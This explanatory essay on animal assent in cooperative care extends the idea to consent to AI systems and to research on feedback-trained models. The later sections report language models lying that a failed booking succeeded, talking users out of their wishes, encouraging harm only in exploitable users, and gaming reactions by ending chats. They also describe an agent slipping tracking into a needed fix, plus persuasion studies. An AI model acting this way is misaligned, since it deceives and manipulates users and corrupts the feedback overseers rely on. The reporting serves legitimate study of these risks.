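The "no change" symbol mattered because the horses had learned to touch boards for rewards. A horse with only one symbol in front of it might have touched it out of habit and had its blanket changed every time. With two symbols, it could give the trained response and still ask the handler to leave things as they were. The question also suited the horses because they knew from experience what a blanket felt like and would quickly feel the result of their choice. Success with blankets doesn't mean that a horse could choose between two treatments whose effects appear months later.

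### A trial in which nobody answered the signal

Animals can evidently be taught to signal, but it is harder to establish whether this makes their treatment less frightening, and the most detailed trial had disappointing results. Böhm ran the training, and her colleague Lukas Wess reported the physiological results in *Effect of cooperative care training on physiological parameters and compliance in dogs* (2021). In the trial, 40 pet dogs in Vienna had two identical veterinary examinations about 140 days apart. Between the examinations, 22 of them attended 8 to 12 one-hour classes and practised at home. Their start signal was putting both front paws on a mat, and their stop signal was stepping off it. The other 18 dogs were the control group.

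The training had no detectable effect on fear. Böhm compared ear position, tail position, tail wagging, avoidance, freezing and lip licking on video, and none changed significantly more in one group than in the other. Wess found no effect on heart rate or its beat-to-beat variability, which tends to fall under stress. He had usable heart recordings of the examinations from at most 16 trained and 17 control dogs, so he could have missed a small effect.

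Compliance got worse among the trained dogs. The vet ended an examination early if a dog repeatedly struggled or tried to escape, or if the owner asked. The vet ended 5 of the trained dogs' examinations early at the first visit and 12 at the second. In the control group, the number fell from 4 to 2. The 12 included all six dogs that the trainer thought had made the most progress in training.

The most likely explanation is that people ignored the dogs' stop signal. To keep the comparison fair, the vet and assistant didn't know which dogs had trained, so they ignored the mat. The owners were supposed to watch it and ask for a stop. Böhm's videos show eight dogs stepping off the mat and two more that did not step onto it at first. In eight of these ten cases, the owner did nothing and the examination continued. Wess suggests that the owners wanted their dogs to get through it. Novack and colleagues'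 count of 21 out of 22 dogs whose stop signal was ignored seems too high, since many of the dogs never clearly gave the signal.

The examination also differed from the training in ways unrelated to the mat. An assistant held each dog lightly throughout, while in training the dogs had been free to move. The vet followed a fixed order and could not slow down for a nervous dog. In 11 of the 12 early endings, the dog was having its temperature taken rectally, and four of those dogs had never finished training for that step.

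Seven of the 12 dogs struggled without first stepping off the mat, as an untrained dog would, so the training hadn't given them an easier way to refuse. More favourably, some of the trained dogs may have learned that they could refuse, and done so. Counting every refusal as poor compliance would then make successful training look like failure.

The comparison may also have been weaker than it looks. The control group did some exercises of its own, so that both groups would spend extra time with their owners. Schützinger (2022), in *Cooperative care training as a means to prepare dogs*, reports that one of these exercises was resting the chin in the owner's hand, the same position Böhm used to prepare some dogs for having their eyes, ears and mouth examined. Wess, Böhm and Schützinger (2022), who published the results as a pilot study, conclude that the dogs' skills transferred poorly to the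 examination. The results don't show what would have happened if the vet had stopped whenever a dog stepped off the mat. A future trial could test this without telling the vet which dogs had trained, because the mat lay on the table for every dog in both groups.

Benoit's advice to clinics addresses the same weakness. She recommends that owners give the veterinary team a written summary of the animal's start and stop behaviours, preferably with video. The animal then practises at the clinic while a staff member watches and gradually joins in. By the time of a real examination, whoever holds the instrument should know the signal and be ready to act on it.

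### Other evidence on fear and compliance

Some trials tested gentle preparation without a trained signal. In *Effect of a Standardized Four-Week Desensitization and Counter-Conditioning Training Program* (2019), Stellato and colleagues studied home training for dogs that were already afraid of the vet, and the dogs improved only slightly. Only 15 of the 27 owners in the training group did the required minimum of practice. Novack and colleagues report that training had no effect on heart rate, breathing, temperature, trembling or vocalising. They also point out that the exercises left out the stethoscope, the thermometer and being lifted onto a table, so the dogs had not prepared for much of what the vet did.

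Changing what happens at the clinic may be more promising. In *Effects of Changing Veterinary Handling Techniques on Canine Behaviour and Physiology*, Squair, Proudfoot and colleagues (2023) followed 28 dogs through four visits in eight weeks. After the first visit, they randomly assigned 14 dogs to routine care and 14 to low-stress handling, which included procedures meant to encourage the dogs to cooperate. Heart rate and two blood measures did not differ between the groups. Squair's dissertation (2023) reports that behaviour did differ, and describes the effect on fear and stress as "profound". The low-stress group received several changes at once, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

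There is less evidence on cats. Riemer and colleagues knew of no study of cooperative care in adult pet cats when they published their review in 2021. They describe one study in which laboratory cats gradually learned to accept blood sampling as kittens and were less stressed by it as adults. In another, cats learned to enter a carrier and stay there over 28 sessions in six weeks. They were less stressed on the journey, and the vet needed less time to examine them.

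In their very small pig study, Jønholt and colleagues compared three minipigs clicker-trained to follow a stick with five that followed food in the trainer's hand. Each pig could walk across unfamiliar plastic-covered mats or return to its pen. All eight crossed, and only one, from the food-following group, showed signs of unease. There was no untrained group, and the recordings of two other clicker-trained pigs were lost, so the researchers could only describe what they saw.

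A larger zoo study, *The Implications of Husbandry Training on Zoo Animal Response Rates*, covered 31 black rhinos, macaques and zebras at six zoos. Animals with formal training responded faster to their keepers' cues than partly trained or untrained ones. The researchers suggest that a fast response may indicate less fear of people. It may equally mean that the animals had been taught to respond to cues. The study was also observational, so the trained animals might have been easier to work with from the start.

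Much of the remaining evidence consists of individual cases. *The Constructional Approach to Zoo Animal Training* (November 2025) describes rabbits at Copenhagen Zoo that fled from a microchip reader. A keeper held the reader far enough away that they stayed calm, rewarded them by removing it, and gradually brought it closer. AAHA's *Less stress and better outcomes with cooperative care* describes Dash, a dog whose family practised at home and made weekly friendly visits to the clinic before his next health check. Such cases show that a method can work for a particular animal with a dedicated handler, but not how often it fails, because people seldom write up failures.

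### How much time it takes

The clearest figures on time come from laboratory monkeys. Oppler, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Behavioral Management in Enhancing Clinical Care and Efficiency*, compared 12 macaques that held out a hind leg for blood sampling with seven that were sedated for it. Sampling took 5.7 minutes on average with cooperation and 14.1 with sedation. The sedated monkeys needed 280 minutes to get back to normal. Two of them vomited and one lost some of its appetite, while the cooperating monkeys had no side effects.

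The comparison is between cooperation and sedation, because all the monkeys had been trained and even the sedated ones presented a leg for the injection. The cooperating monkeys also had a surgically implanted port that made the vein easier to reach, which may explain some of the speed. The training used mixed reinforcement, not rewards alone.

Training took an average of 2.4 hours per rhesus macaque and 3.7 hours per cynomolgus macaque, in short sessions over about four months. If each cooperative sample saves 8.4 minutes, staff recover those hours after about 17 to 26 samples, or sooner if someone would otherwise have to watch the monkey wake from sedation. A single sedation takes more of the monkey's time than all of its training. Staff therefore seem likely to recover the training time quickly with animals that give blood often. Training is harder to justify on time alone for a pet that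 sees the vet once a year, especially since the dogs in Vienna did no better after at least eight hours of classes.

### Does the choice itself help?

An animal in cooperative care receives food, gets used to the procedure in small steps and can stop it. Any of these might calm the animal, and they nearly always come together. To isolate the effect of choice, researchers could train two groups with the same food and the same steps but let only one group control the pauses. Each animal in the other group would get a pause whenever its partner in the first group asked for one. No published trial of veterinary handling appears to have done this.

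Novack and colleagues suggest that choice may reduce pain, citing an experiment by Lee and colleagues with 21 people. The participants learned to select one cue that led to mild pain and another that led to severe pain. The experimenters then sometimes delivered the severe stimulus after the mild cue, and participants rated it as less painful than when it followed the severe cue. Because participants had selected a cue in both cases, the difference is better evidence that expecting mild pain reduces pain than that having a choice does.

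*On your terms or mine* (Truong et al., 2024) compared gentle touching that a familiar person imposed on pigs with contact that the pigs could begin and shape themselves. The pigs behaved slightly differently in the two conditions but showed no clear preference for either. The researchers think the pigs may have become frustrated when the person's behaviour changed, either because they had less control or because they expected something else. However, being stroked by a familiar person is pleasant or at least harmless for most pigs, and being able to stop the procedure may matter more to an animal facing a needle.

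## When an animal's yes is free

If a dog gets treats only for resting its chin on a towel during eye drops, it may stay because it doesn't mind the drops, or just because it is hungry. Nobody holds it, and it can lift its chin whenever it likes, but it gives up food each time. Faunalytics' *The Ethical Implications Of “Volunteering” In Animal Research* reports that researchers often call an animal's participation "voluntary" when they mean only that nobody physically restrained it. Captivity, training and the way people arrange an animal's surroundings can also influence what it does.

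Annette Pedersen, who works at Copenhagen Zoo, has asked whether start buttons and the bucket game are voluntary at all. In *Degrees of Freedom*, a talk at the University of Copenhagen, Pedersen (2025) also asked what trainers do when an animal hesitates. They may offer a better treat or make the animal keener on food. Either can turn hesitation into a yes without making the animal like the procedure any better.

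### Counting the ways to get food

The psychologist Israel Goldiamond proposed a measure of this problem in the 1970s. It depends on the critical consequence, the outcome that keeps a behaviour going. For the hungry dog on the towel this is food, and for a dog that snaps at the vet it is the vet backing away. An animal with n ways to reach the critical consequence has n − 1 degrees of freedom.

Pedersen illustrates the measure with Baika, an animal that gets fish in training sessions. If Baika can get fish only by opening its mouth when the trainer signals, it has 1 − 1 = 0 degrees of freedom. If touching a target also earns fish, it has one degree of freedom, and if looking at the trainer does too, it has two. Pedersen says an animal needs at least one degree of freedom for a genuine choice. A route counts only if the animal can use it, so a target that Baika has never learned to touch doesn't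 count.

The Danish minipigs had one degree of freedom by this measure because they got apple juice both on the shelf and back in the pen. The dogs in the Vienna trial got no treat when they stepped off their mat. If they stayed on the mat for the treats, they had zero degrees of freedom.

Giving an animal another way to earn a reward can also make it more cooperative. Novack and colleagues describe a beluga whale that had begun to refuse difficult tasks, such as presenting her tail for a blood draw. Her trainer, Ken Ramirez, suspected that she had lost trust in the younger members of the team. He let her touch a target for a reward at any time, even when someone had just asked for something else. Her refusal rate fell from 38 percent to 2 percent. The drop is less impressive if touching the target instead of presenting her tail no longer counted as a refusal, and it comes from only one whale.

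### Rats that seemed to work for food

A trainer can count the routes to food correctly and still misjudge an animal that is after something else. *The Constructional Approach to Zoo Animal Training* summarises an experiment from an unpublished 2025 master's thesis by Hannah McGee at the University of North Texas. Her rats had learned a task that earned them food, and they appeared to be doing it for the food. Pedersen describes a rat on a table that seemed to be working for peanut butter. McGee then gave the rats two ways to get food and two ways to escape:

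| What the rat could get | One way | Another way |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Do the trained task | Eat freely available food |
| Escape | Go into a tunnel | Leave the training platform |

The rats reliably chose escape. The review concludes that they had mainly been working to get away from the training situation, and that food had never been the critical consequence. This could happen if, for example, finishing the task brought the session closer to its end. An observer would see the same behavior from a rat working to escape as from one working for peanut butter.

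The rats needed a second way to reach each outcome because the same behaviour can have several explanations. A rat that ignores free food and continues the task must be getting something besides food from the task. A rat that runs into a tunnel may only like tunnels, as burrowing animals do, but if it also leaves by the edge of the platform, it probably wants to be somewhere else.

The summary doesn't give the number of rats or how often they left, so the experiment is more useful as a demonstration of method than as evidence about rats in general. Part of the result also has a simpler explanation, which is that a rat that has just eaten its fill of free food has less reason to stay, whatever kept it working before.

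In *What is Assent?*, which she wrote after hearing McGee speak, the illustrator Lili Chin asks the question behind the experiment: how can anyone know that animals eat a treat because it is what they really want? Pedersen's most extreme example is a pigeon in a laboratory chamber that seems to want electric shocks, but stops seeking them as soon as it has an alternative. Addiction researchers have similarly concluded that a rat that can take only a drug may be a poor model of a person with other things to do. Kearns (2025) explains that this is why many studies in the past 15 years have let rats choose between a drug and something else.

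### The tiger that ate while watching his keeper

A male Amur tiger that came to Copenhagen Zoo in March 2022 settled down with every keeper but one, whom Heidenreich and Pedersen (2026) call Holger in *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare*. The tiger stared at Holger, raised his lip and growled, sometimes just at the sound of Holger's voice, and nobody ever found out why.

The team first tried food. One keeper fed the tiger his favourite pieces while Holger gradually moved closer, a method that had worked with the other keepers. The tiger ate, but he watched Holger the whole time. He stopped eating when Holger approached and started again when Holger withdrew.

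Heidenreich and Pedersen explain this as one contingency superimposed on another. A contingency is a link between a situation, a behaviour and its result. Growling already made Holger go away. The team added a second contingency, in which staying put brought meat, but left the first in place. The tiger wanted the meat and wanted Holger gone. Worse, whenever the tiger was calm enough to eat, Holger took this as a sign to come closer, so calm behaviour brought the tiger more of what he disliked.

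The team then made distance the reward. Zaco, the senior keeper, fed the tiger for lying quietly but couldn't see what Holger was doing, so the food no longer depended on how the tiger reacted to Holger. Holger started about two metres away, took a small step forward and stepped back before the tiger showed any aggression. If the tiger's whiskers rose or his lip tensed, Holger withdrew at once. When the tiger growled in one session, Holger left immediately, without waiting for the growling to stop. The tiger could now make Holger go away either by staying calm or by growling, which gave him one degree of freedom.

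This took eight sessions over about five weeks, totaling about 42 minutes. In the eighth, Holger stood at the fence for ten seconds and the tiger paid him no particular attention. After three more sessions to check that the change would last, Holger began feeding and training the tiger himself. The tiger started chuffing, a friendly sound tigers make, when he heard Holger coming. Heidenreich and Pedersen report no relapse since March 2023.

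The tiger clearly changed, but distance may not have been the reason. The team kept no detailed record of the earlier attempt with food, so nobody can compare the two methods properly. Zaco was also still feeding the tiger throughout. And the tiger may simply have got used to seeing the same man come and go harmlessly. Heidenreich and Pedersen cite an experiment in which rats gradually met something they feared, some of them while eating. The rats that ate lost less fear than those that met it without food, and did no better than untreated rats. This supports their doubts about food, but it also shows that gradual exposure can work without distance as a reward.

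Most of the other evidence is no stronger. Heidenreich and Pedersen count at least 14 studies of this approach, in animals from dogs to iguanas, but many are graduate theses from one laboratory at the University of North Texas. The zoo evidence comes mostly from individual cases, although another team recently reported similar results with three tigers. For comparison, Heidenreich and Pedersen mention a capybara that needed 52.5 hours of food-based treatment for its fear. The capybara was a different species with a different problem, so the gap between 42 minutes and 52.5 hours is weak evidence about the two methods. Heidenreich also runs a company that offers courses in using distance this way.

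### Two routes to the same needle

Suppose a monkey can earn a banana by holding out either arm for the same injection. It has two ways to get the banana and therefore one degree of freedom, so by Pedersen's standard it has a genuine choice. The monkey can indeed choose which arm to use, but it can avoid the injection only by going without the banana.

A trainer can catch this by also counting the routes that avoid the needle. Suppose n routes lead to food and k of them involve the needle. The degrees of freedom are n − 1 whatever k is, but the monkey can refuse the needle and still eat only if n − k is at least one:

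| How the monkey can get the banana | Degrees of freedom for food (n − 1) | Routes without the needle (n − k) |
|---|---|---|
| Left arm only | 0 | 0 |
| Left or right arm | 1 | 0 |
| Left arm, or walking away | 1 | 1 |
| Left arm, right arm, or walking away | 2 | 1 |

The minipigs could choose a route without the needle. A monkey that can only choose which arm to offer has the same degrees of freedom but is much less free, because either choice leads to the needle.

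Someone who uses Goldiamond's measure could reply that avoiding the needle is also a consequence, and that the trainer should count the routes to it separately. The monkey that can offer either arm can avoid the needle only by going hungry, so it has no degrees of freedom for that consequence. McGee did something similar when she gave her rats two routes to food and two to escape. The reply seems good, but it means that a count of degrees of freedom is meaningless until someone specifies the consequence, and that the trainer has to guess in advance what the animal might want to avoid.

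Novack and colleagues instead subtract degrees of freedom for unpleasant requirements. If a dog must sit to get its dinner and sitting hurts, they give it −1 degrees of freedom. The negative number shows that this dog is worse off than one that sits comfortably, but its size is arbitrary. There is no obvious reason why a painful sit should cancel exactly one route, or why an injection should subtract the same amount as an aching hip.

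The routes also have to be about equally good. A dog that gets roast chicken for accepting a nail trim and a dry biscuit for walking away can get food either way, but it may still put up with the trim for the chicken. *The Constructional Approach to Zoo Animal Training* therefore tells trainers to check that the options lead to equivalent rewards. Pedersen goes further and says that a choice is genuine only if it has no downside for the animal. Hardly any choice passes that test, since one route almost always takes more effort than another. In practice, a trainer might offer better food for walking away until the dog sometimes chooses that, and then see how often it still comes for the trim.

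### Whether a reward can coerce

*The Constructional Approach to Zoo Animal Training* argues that even positive reinforcement can coerce an animal when only one behaviour earns the reward. One objection is that this would make almost every offer coercive. Few people would say a child is being coerced if washing the car is the only way to earn pocket money.

The objection holds for luxuries but is much weaker for necessities. A well-fed pig that can get apple juice only by standing on a shelf loses a treat if it walks away, while a dog that can get its dinner only by having its nails clipped goes without dinner if it refuses. Goldiamond's measure gives both animals zero because it counts only the ways to get the reward, not how badly the animal needs it. Calling food "critical" helps a little, but juice could be called critical too if it is what keeps the pig on the shelf.

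The philosophical concept of a threat may describe the difference better. *Highway to (Digital) Surveillance*, an article about insurers that ask customers for personal data, defines a threat partly as making it impossible for someone to have a certain combination of things. The person making the threat must also intend to make one of the options less attractive. The dog wants to eat dinner and keep its nails untrimmed. An owner who withholds dinner to get the nails done deliberately makes that combination impossible, which is close to a threat. If the owner instead offers cheese in addition to dinner, the dog can still refuse the trim and eat dinner.

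A dog that is hungry because its owner was stuck in traffic will accept a nail trim for food as readily as one whose owner delayed dinner on purpose. The owner's intentions matter when deciding whether the dog has been wronged, but in both cases the dog's acceptance is poor evidence that it doesn't mind having its nails clipped. People can therefore disagree about whether a reward is coercive and still agree that it makes an animal's willingness hard to read.

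Using distance as a reward raises a more serious worry. Holger walked towards a tiger who couldn't stand him, and rewarded the tiger by leaving. Like a blackmailer, he offered relief from a problem he had created. The tiger might have been happier if Holger had never come.

Heidenreich and Pedersen reply that coercion means having only one route to a critical consequence, and a demanding one. The tiger could still get rid of Holger by growling, and the training gave him an easier way to do it. They also distinguish between introducing something unpleasant, such as an electric shock, to make an animal escape it and working with something already in the animal's life. Holger was a keeper at the zoo, so the tiger would have met him anyway. They add that the aim is to end the fear so that the animal can work for food without conflict. They concede that the method can be coercive without these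 safeguards.

The reply is convincing about the growl. In many methods, the trainer waits until the animal stops protesting, which teaches it that protest is useless, but Holger left when the tiger growled. The reply is less convincing about whether the tiger had to meet Holger at all. Other keepers got on with the tiger, so the zoo could perhaps have given Holger different animals. Even if it may have had good reasons not to, Holger's presence was the zoo's decision and not just a fact of the tiger's life. The tiger could influence how long each visit lasted but not whether there would be another.

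Heidenreich and Pedersen's other case, at Dublin Zoo in April 2026, shows how this kind of freedom can end. A power cut had set off a fire alarm and let cold air into the orangutans' night quarters, and the next afternoon one female hesitated to go back in. Another orangutan was waiting outside for her space. The keepers gave her food for going a little way in and let her return to the main house as a reward for staying calm. When someone moved a door handle, she fled, and nobody stopped her. About 15 minutes after they started, she was calm inside, and the keepers closed the door behind her.

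She could leave at any point until then, but not afterwards. Her calm behaviour is fairly good evidence that she was no longer frightened of the room. It is weaker evidence that she agreed to spend the night there, because the keepers had to get her in somehow and she was never free to sleep in the main house.

### Offering the benefit without the AI

People also put up with things to get something they need. Suppose a tenant can claim housing benefit only through a council's chatbot, which keeps her conversations and uses them to train later versions. Logging in every month shows that she needs help with the rent, but not that she likes the chatbot or accepts what it does with her words. If the council adds a telephone version that also keeps her conversations, she gains one choice and is in much the same position as the monkey that can choose which arm to hold out.

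This is an inference from animals to people, and unlike the monkey, the tenant can complain. But a complaint is easy to overlook when usage keeps rising. The same caution applies to the pull requests that AI agents open on GitHub. Counting them shows how much people use agents, but not how many programmers would rather not use them and do so because their employer expects it.

An AI agent can cause this problem within a single request. Suppose the checkout on the shop owner's website has broken, and the agent proposes one change that repairs it and also starts tracking her visitors. She approves because customers can't pay. If developers use her approval as training data, the reward model will learn to score both the repair and the tracking more highly. The agent could avoid this by offering the repair alone and asking about tracking separately. If she agreed to the tracking once her checkout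 worked, her approval would be much stronger evidence that she wanted it.

This suggests a general test, to offer people the same benefit without the AI and see what they do. Novack and colleagues describe a close precedent, a study in which Rajaraman and colleagues let people with dangerous behaviour, such as self-injury or aggression, choose between taking part in treatment, spending time with things they were thought to enjoy without having to earn them, and leaving. They overwhelmingly chose treatment. Since they could have had the enjoyable things without it, they probably valued something about the treatment itself. Pedersen likewise says that giving animals other ways to get the benefit can reveal good reasons for taking part, such as enjoying the activity or the learning.

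The council could run the test like this:

1. It works out what people come to the chatbot for, in this case a correct payment on time.
2. It picks 500 tenants at random and offers them a human adviser who can arrange the same payment, on the same day and after the same wait.
3. It lets them try both and switch back and forth without having to give a reason.
4. It counts how many are using the adviser after a few months.

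If 300 of the 500 end up with the adviser, roughly 60 percent of all tenants would probably prefer one and are using the chatbot for lack of an alternative. For the 200 who stay, that choice is better evidence that they are content with the chatbot than their earlier use was, though some may never have opened the letter. To test whether tenants object to a particular condition, the council has to remove only that condition. It could offer another 500 tenants the same chatbot without training on their conversations. A tenant who likes the chatbot but objects to the training would stay with it in the first trial and switch to the other version in the second.

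However, switching doesn't necessarily mean objecting. Clinical Research News' *When Kids Can Assent To Trial Participation, It Gets Complicated* (2022) reports a story from the bioethicist David Wendler about an eight-year-old boy with a rare condition. Asked to give blood for research, the boy wanted to know whether he could stay on the floor and play with his friends if he said no. Wendler wondered whether this was really a choice. If the boy chose to play, the researchers would learn only that he preferred playing to giving blood, which they could have guessed. They wouldn't learn whether he was strongly against giving blood. Similarly, a tenant may prefer a friendly adviser and still find the chatbot acceptable.

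People also have to be able to use the alternative. *On Power and Freedom* (2020) proposes that definitions of coercion could include taking away the resources people need to earn a reward, and in some cases failing to provide them. A tenant who has let the chatbot fill in her forms for three years may no longer know how to do it herself. A paper form would then be an alternative she can't use, like the target that Baika never learned to touch. The council would do better to keep the alternative available from the start, or to help people use it.

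Pressure from other people can also take away the option to refuse. In *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, a patient who had "technically" entered hospital voluntarily describes so much pressure and guilt that there seemed to be no other choice. An employee whose manager praises the AI tool at every meeting may feel similar pressure when she fills in a form that lets her opt out. An anonymous choice would be more informative, but it would still show only what she wants now, and months of using the tool may have changed that.

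A council that wants to know what tenants think of its chatbot can run a trial with 500 of them for much less than it would cost to hire advisers for everyone. But only those 500 get a free choice. If most of them leave the chatbot and the council keeps it as the only route for everyone else, the council can no longer treat the other tenants' logging in as a sign that they accept the chatbot.

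## Training a preference instead of reading it

Laboratory mice sometimes learn to back into a corner of the cage so that nobody can get them out for an experiment. The philosopher Jane Johnson, who gives this example in *A New Strategy for Animal Research*, describes three ways researchers can respond to a refusal. They can override it, train the animal to stop refusing, or change the procedure.

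A researcher who overrides a refusal, unlike one who ignores it, has considered it and decided that something else matters more. Overriding it may be justified if the animal is ill and the study offers a treatment. But an animal whose refusals never work may learn that nothing it does makes any difference, and the researcher misses an early sign that something is wrong.

Researchers can respond to that sign by changing the procedure. Rodents that struggle when researchers push a drug into their stomachs through a tube could eat it in a gel instead. The tube raises blood pressure and heart rate and can rupture the oesophagus, so the struggling reflects a real problem. Johnson also suggests excusing animals that refuse, rehoming those that keep refusing, and not starting studies that animals are bound to refuse, such as toxicology tests.

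Training can make procedures less stressful, but Johnson warns that it may also hide a welfare problem that a refusal would have revealed. If researchers had trained the rodents to swallow the tube calmly, they might never have thought of the gel. Johnson compares training to the work of Temple Grandin, who redesigned abattoirs so that animals would be less afraid on their way to slaughter. Her designs reduce the animals' suffering, but they also make it easier for the slaughter to continue.

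### Losing the fear or only the refusal

Suppose two dogs, Bella and Max, used to fight the nail clippers and now stand still for them. Bella is no longer afraid of the clippers. Max dislikes them as much as ever, but he has learned that he gets chicken only if he stands still. Both dogs look calm to their owner, although training has changed only Bella's preference.

The owner could find out more by watching what happens when the trims get worse. Say each dog refuses one trim in 20 with sharp clippers. When the clippers are blunt and pinch, Bella refuses 12 in 20 and Max still refuses only one. Bella can evidently still object when a trim hurts, but the owner can learn almost nothing from Max's stillness about how the trim feels to him. She doesn't have to hurt the dogs on purpose, because clippers go blunt and paws get sore anyway. She only has to note what each dog does on those days.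 She would need several of them, because Bella might forgive one pinch from someone she trusts.

By this standard, at least one of the Danish minipigs could still refuse after training, since the female that fell off the ramp would afterwards go only halfway into the wagon. The Norwegian horses' answers also changed with the weather. They asked for blankets in wind and rain but not when it was nice. The male minipig that stayed put while a technician missed his vein three times is harder to interpret. Perhaps the needle hardly bothered him, or perhaps he had learned to stand there whatever happened.

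Even a real loss of fear isn't always good for the animal. A dog benefits from losing its fear of a stethoscope, which can't hurt it. But an animal about to receive a toxic dose is right to be afraid, and a trainer who removes that fear makes the animal easier to harm.

### Why changing a person's mind can pay

Trainers change an animal's preferences on purpose, but an AI system may come to change a person's preferences without anyone intending it, if developers reward the system for approval the person gives afterwards.

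Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, showed this with a mathematical model in which a person's preferences can change and the system's actions can change them. Let θ be the person's state of mind and R(a, θ) the score that a person in that state gives to action a. If the person scores every action as it happens, the system's total after n steps is

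R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + … + R(aₙ, θₙ).

Since θ can differ from one step to the next, the system can raise the total in two ways. It can choose actions the person already likes, or it can move the person into a state of mind that produces higher scores.

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Suppose doing nothing scores 0. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories at first, so he gives the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each later one +100. The total after n steps is −100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2), which is positive from the third step on. A system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore does best by converting Bob, although he would have objected at the start.

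The result depends on which Bob does the scoring:

| Steps of showing Bob conspiracy theories | Bob scores each step as it happens | Bob as he was at the start scores every step | Bob as he is at the end scores every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 | +300 |

Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human feedback is closest to scoring by Bob at the end, because judges rate an answer after reading it. Training then rewards influence from the first step.

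Scoring the system by Bob's original preferences works in this example, but it wouldn't if Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when developers recorded them. The system would keep feeding him theories and would draw him back whenever he began to doubt them. Original preferences can also be self-defeating. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that served this ambition would encourage him until he became a poet and hated it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar problem for whole societies, where a system that follows people's past preferences matches what they want less closely as their values change.

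Developers could also reward the system only for its next step. That would protect Bob if he scored each step as it happened, because the system would lose 100 points for the first conspiracy theory. It would not protect people from clickbait, which gets a click immediately but reduces trust later. Only a system that plans further ahead would take that loss of trust into account, so no single planning horizon prevents every kind of harmful influence.

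The numbers in the example are invented, and real people rarely change their minds completely after one step. The model shows that rewarding a system for approval can also reward it for influencing what people prefer. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces such influence and whether people give way to it.

### From simulated users to real ones

Later in 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, in which they trained small language models over repeated rounds. In each round, a model talked with simulated users, another language model rated the first model's replies thumbs up or down on the users' behalf, and the researchers trained the first model on those ratings.

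In one task the model had to book a flight with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had worked. The researchers then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the model learned to discourage users from travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This is close to what happened to Bob, since users who no longer wanted the flight had no reason to complain, and the model earned approval by changing the wish it had failed to fulfil.

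The models also learned whom to influence. In simulated therapy, one model encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use only in users whose background suggested they would reward the encouragement, even when such users made up just 2 percent of the total. It treated nearly everyone else properly, so the problem would barely have shown in average results. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change either.

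Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, and they wrote the instructions that made some of those users reward bad advice. Their models are also small by present standards. The evidence since 2024 comes from people using real products, and it is less dramatic.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about one reply in a thousand. The version trained most strongly for hearts received 28 percent more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model had learned to end conversations, sometimes saying goodbye repeatedly to users who were still typing. It was gaming the ratings, but there is no sign that it changed what users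 wanted.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying changed beliefs and values. The researchers used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really theirs, or to actions at odds with their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

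In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, often by sending a message Claude had written for them, and many of these users expressed regret. Users marked Claude down for harm they noticed, but they may not have noticed that their beliefs were false.

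A system trained on these ratings could learn to mislead people, but the ratings don't show that any system has. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to requests designed to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgement. Selecting answers this way made such takeovers neither much more nor much less common.

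### How far an AI can move people

Rewarding a system for changing people's minds matters more if the system is good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI models moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary people recruited online, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. They were still 4.1 points behind after further coaching in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them.

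The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their minds better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false.

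The AI also raised more money than canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for Save the Children. After talking to the AI, people gave the charity 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had chatted about something neutral. The canvassers increased donations by 7 pence over the same neutral group.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This is reassuring about lasting changes, but if a system's reward comes from a rating at the end of a conversation, people give that rating while the effect is largest, so a shift that lasts an hour would be enough to raise it.

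These people had signed up to discuss an issue with someone who might argue with them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion in everyday use. They built a chatbot, had 3,160 American voters use it for at least four weeks, and then randomly assigned them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of those two groups each had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

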